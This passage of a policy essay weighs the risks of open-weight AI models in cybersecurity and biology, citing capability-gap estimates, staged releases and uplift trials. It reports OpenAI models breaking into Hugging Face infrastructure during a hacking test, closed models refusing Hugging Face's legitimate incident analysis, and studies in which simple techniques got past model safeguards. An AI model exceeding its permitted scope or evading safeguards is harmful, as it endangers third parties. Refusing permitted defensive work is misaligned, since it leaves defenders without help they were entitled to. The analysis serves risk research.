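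Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, turn marginal risk into a general procedure. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Under the framework, the scrutiny a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only simpler checks.

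This baseline shifts as closed models improve, so an open-weight model of a given ability qualifies for lighter checks over time, even if the public is no better protected. To limit this, Tse and colleagues also set "red lines", fixed limits that no release may cross whatever other developers have done. They ask developers to review regularly whether the accumulated risk warrants a different threshold. They also make the threshold depend on how well society can withstand the harm.

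For models with intermediate risk, they recommend staged or restricted release. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives some defenders a head start, but only those the developer selects.

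## Who has gained in cybersecurity and biology

In July 2026 AI companies began to argue in public about whether open weights help attackers or defenders. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had just launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models. On 24 July NVIDIA and dozens of other companies argued in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities". Three days later 37 companies, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, founded an alliance to make the same argument, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

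Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that nobody should assume broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as an example. He opposed a ban on open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Both sides had commercial interests. NVIDIA sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and other signatories host such models. Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. But commercial interest doesn't explain every position, since Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and both signed the letter after first abstaining.

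### How far behind open-weight models are

If open-weight models are well behind closed ones, defenders can use the stronger closed models first. The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this gap for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst and the hardest needing an expert with ten years' experience. The other was a group of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help.

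GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI therefore put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

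The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices help both sides, but they may matter more to defenders. Withers (2025) warned in *Tipping the Scales* that if the best AI becomes expensive to run, defenders won't be able to afford it for everything they have to protect, while attackers can spend their money on a few targets. Cheap models that are a few months behind the best ones ease that problem.

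AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested Kimi K3. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The Last Ones is easier than a real company's network because nobody is defending it, triggering alarms carries no penalty, and its designers built in a route for the attacker.

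The two institutes also tested whether models could write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The tests covered 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

GLM-5.3 soon overtook Kimi K3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits by itself. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but they also cite a CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

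Later estimates of the gap depend on what people measure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used an index of hacking ability from the research institute Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability.

| Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months |
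| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

These estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap in hacking has grown or shrunk since July. Closed models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted attack route. Both models broke into it in every completed run, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra was already public in October, so if open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills by about spring 2027.

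### Removing hacking from the training data

A developer can try to widen the gap. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did not want the released weights to push hacking ability beyond what already existed.

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, while a version trained with the hacking material left in scored 90.5%. The original Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material lowered the score by about ten points, but the model's other training raised it far more. Hacking skill is probably in large part programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept,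 so it may be hard to release a model that programs well but hacks badly.

The release may still have added little risk. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers already had a slightly better model. By the same reasoning, the release gave defenders little they lacked.

### Using the gap to prepare

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw. Software makers immediately use it to find and fix these flaws, and the patches take six months to reach users. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, users are exposed for two months. If it takes seven months, they aren't exposed at all. But if software makers first need three months to find and fix the flaws, users are exposed for five months when the open-weight model catches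 up after four months, and for two months when it catches up after seven.

The example is too optimistic in assuming that attackers can't use the closed model in the meantime, because safeguards on closed models sometimes fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

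Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for hacking at the time, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and that open-weight models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived by September. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave its security partners a much shorter head start of two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

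Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the patch. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking reports, writing patches and shipping them. Their model divides the total cost of all stages by the number of genuine flaws.

Suppose a project receives 100 reports, of which 20 describe real flaws. Producing the reports costs $10,000, checking them costs $20,000, and preparing and shipping the fixes costs $50,000, so each of the 20 fixes costs $4,000. If AI cuts the cost of producing the reports to $100, the cost per fix falls only to about $3,500. AI can also help with the later stages, but someone still has to review each patch before it goes out.

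Large organisations can manage hundreds of bug reports from an AI model. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla, which reported that Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs fixed in a single version of its Firefox browser. Volunteers who maintain a small open-source program may not have time to read that many reports.

The bottleneck for attackers is turning a flaw into a working exploit, not fixing it. Pesoli and colleagues stress that exploiting a flaw is much harder than finding one. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them therefore helps defenders more. Kimi K3 was roughly like this in July, at least for Chrome. GLM-5.3 eases the attackers' bottleneck more than the defenders'.

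Patches can help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could create working exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. That is easier for a browser that updates itself than for a hospital that has to test each update against its other systems.

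### Why defenders might win later

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growing investment favours attackers first and defenders later, which gives some reason for optimism. A simplified example shows how this could work for software flaws. A program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use only the flaws they have found that defenders have not fixed.

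| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if half the fixes reach users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the middle column, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws. After that they help defenders, because there is little left for attackers to find. If only half of the fixes reach users, as in the last column, better tools never start to help defenders. The optimistic argument therefore depends on patching flaws as well as finding them. It also assumes that programmers don't add new flaws faster than defenders can remove old ones.

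*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites polling that suggests experts also expect attackers to gain first. Withers judged in 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but gave several reasons why this might change. One is that AI tools still make mistakes. A criminal can tolerate a failed attack, but a company may be unwilling to let an unreliable system change its network.

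In October 2026 researchers disclosed many serious software flaws within a short time. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also read reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were patching. The episode fits the first phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it provides little evidence of how much open-weight models contributed.

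### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case of an open-weight model helping defenders came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. To find out what the agents had done, the company's security team first tried using commercial closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

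The Hugging Face team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking skills. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work. It later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders greater access to its models.

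The incident is good evidence that safeguards can block legitimate defenders in an emergency, and that defenders can use an open-weight model instead. It also weakens one part of the companies' letter, because GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse an attack by some of the best closed models despite being months behind them. For this kind of work, defenders needed a model that would not refuse the task more than they needed one as capable as the attacker's.

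One case can't show how often this happens or whether it outweighs the help that open-weight models give to criminals. A closed model might also have worked if Hugging Face had already been in a trusted access programme, but Hugging Face would have had to send it sensitive data. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run before an incident, and says the case is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

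GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it rarely refuses requests. According to The Next Web, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

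### Why biology may favour attackers

Amodei's argument about biology has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic.
2. The necessary materials are widely available.
3. Defending people against such a virus would take years, even if everything went well.
4. Developers can't reliably control or withdraw a model once its weights are public.

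The premise that defence against biological threats is slow has strong support. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within about a year of the outbreak, but producing and distributing enough for the world took much longer. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it does less to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution. Giving defenders the same model as attackers therefore helps them less in biology than in software.

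The premise about control is also well supported for current models. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons). Developers may be able to do better by removing dangerous material from the training data, which seems more promising in biology than in hacking.

### What the biology experiments found

It is much less certain whether models help people make biological weapons. Early evidence suggested that they added little to web search. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation asked teams to plan an attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

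OpenAI ran a similar experiment the same year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised their accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant. A study of 100 people could easily miss a modest effect, and GPT-4 is now very old.

By 2025 models were giving more help with written tasks. In a small trial that Anthropic reported with the release of Claude Opus 4, people who used the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Open-weight models were close behind closed ones. *Threat Actor Profiling* reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed model o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate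 for human experts.

An AI model that answers biology questions well doesn't necessarily help novices do better laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences weren't statistically significant either.

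This trial supports the reply that skills remain a barrier. People who make this reply also see materials as a barrier, since companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers and refuse dangerous orders. Such screening works whichever model a customer has used, and governments can tighten it after a model's release. But a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so screening protects well only if nearly all suppliers do it.

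These barriers reduce the risk from untrained people more than the risk from people who have laboratory skills and lack only some specialist knowledge. This second group is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", and a trial with novices provides little evidence about them. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

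The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so anyone can now download a more capable model than the novices in the trial had.
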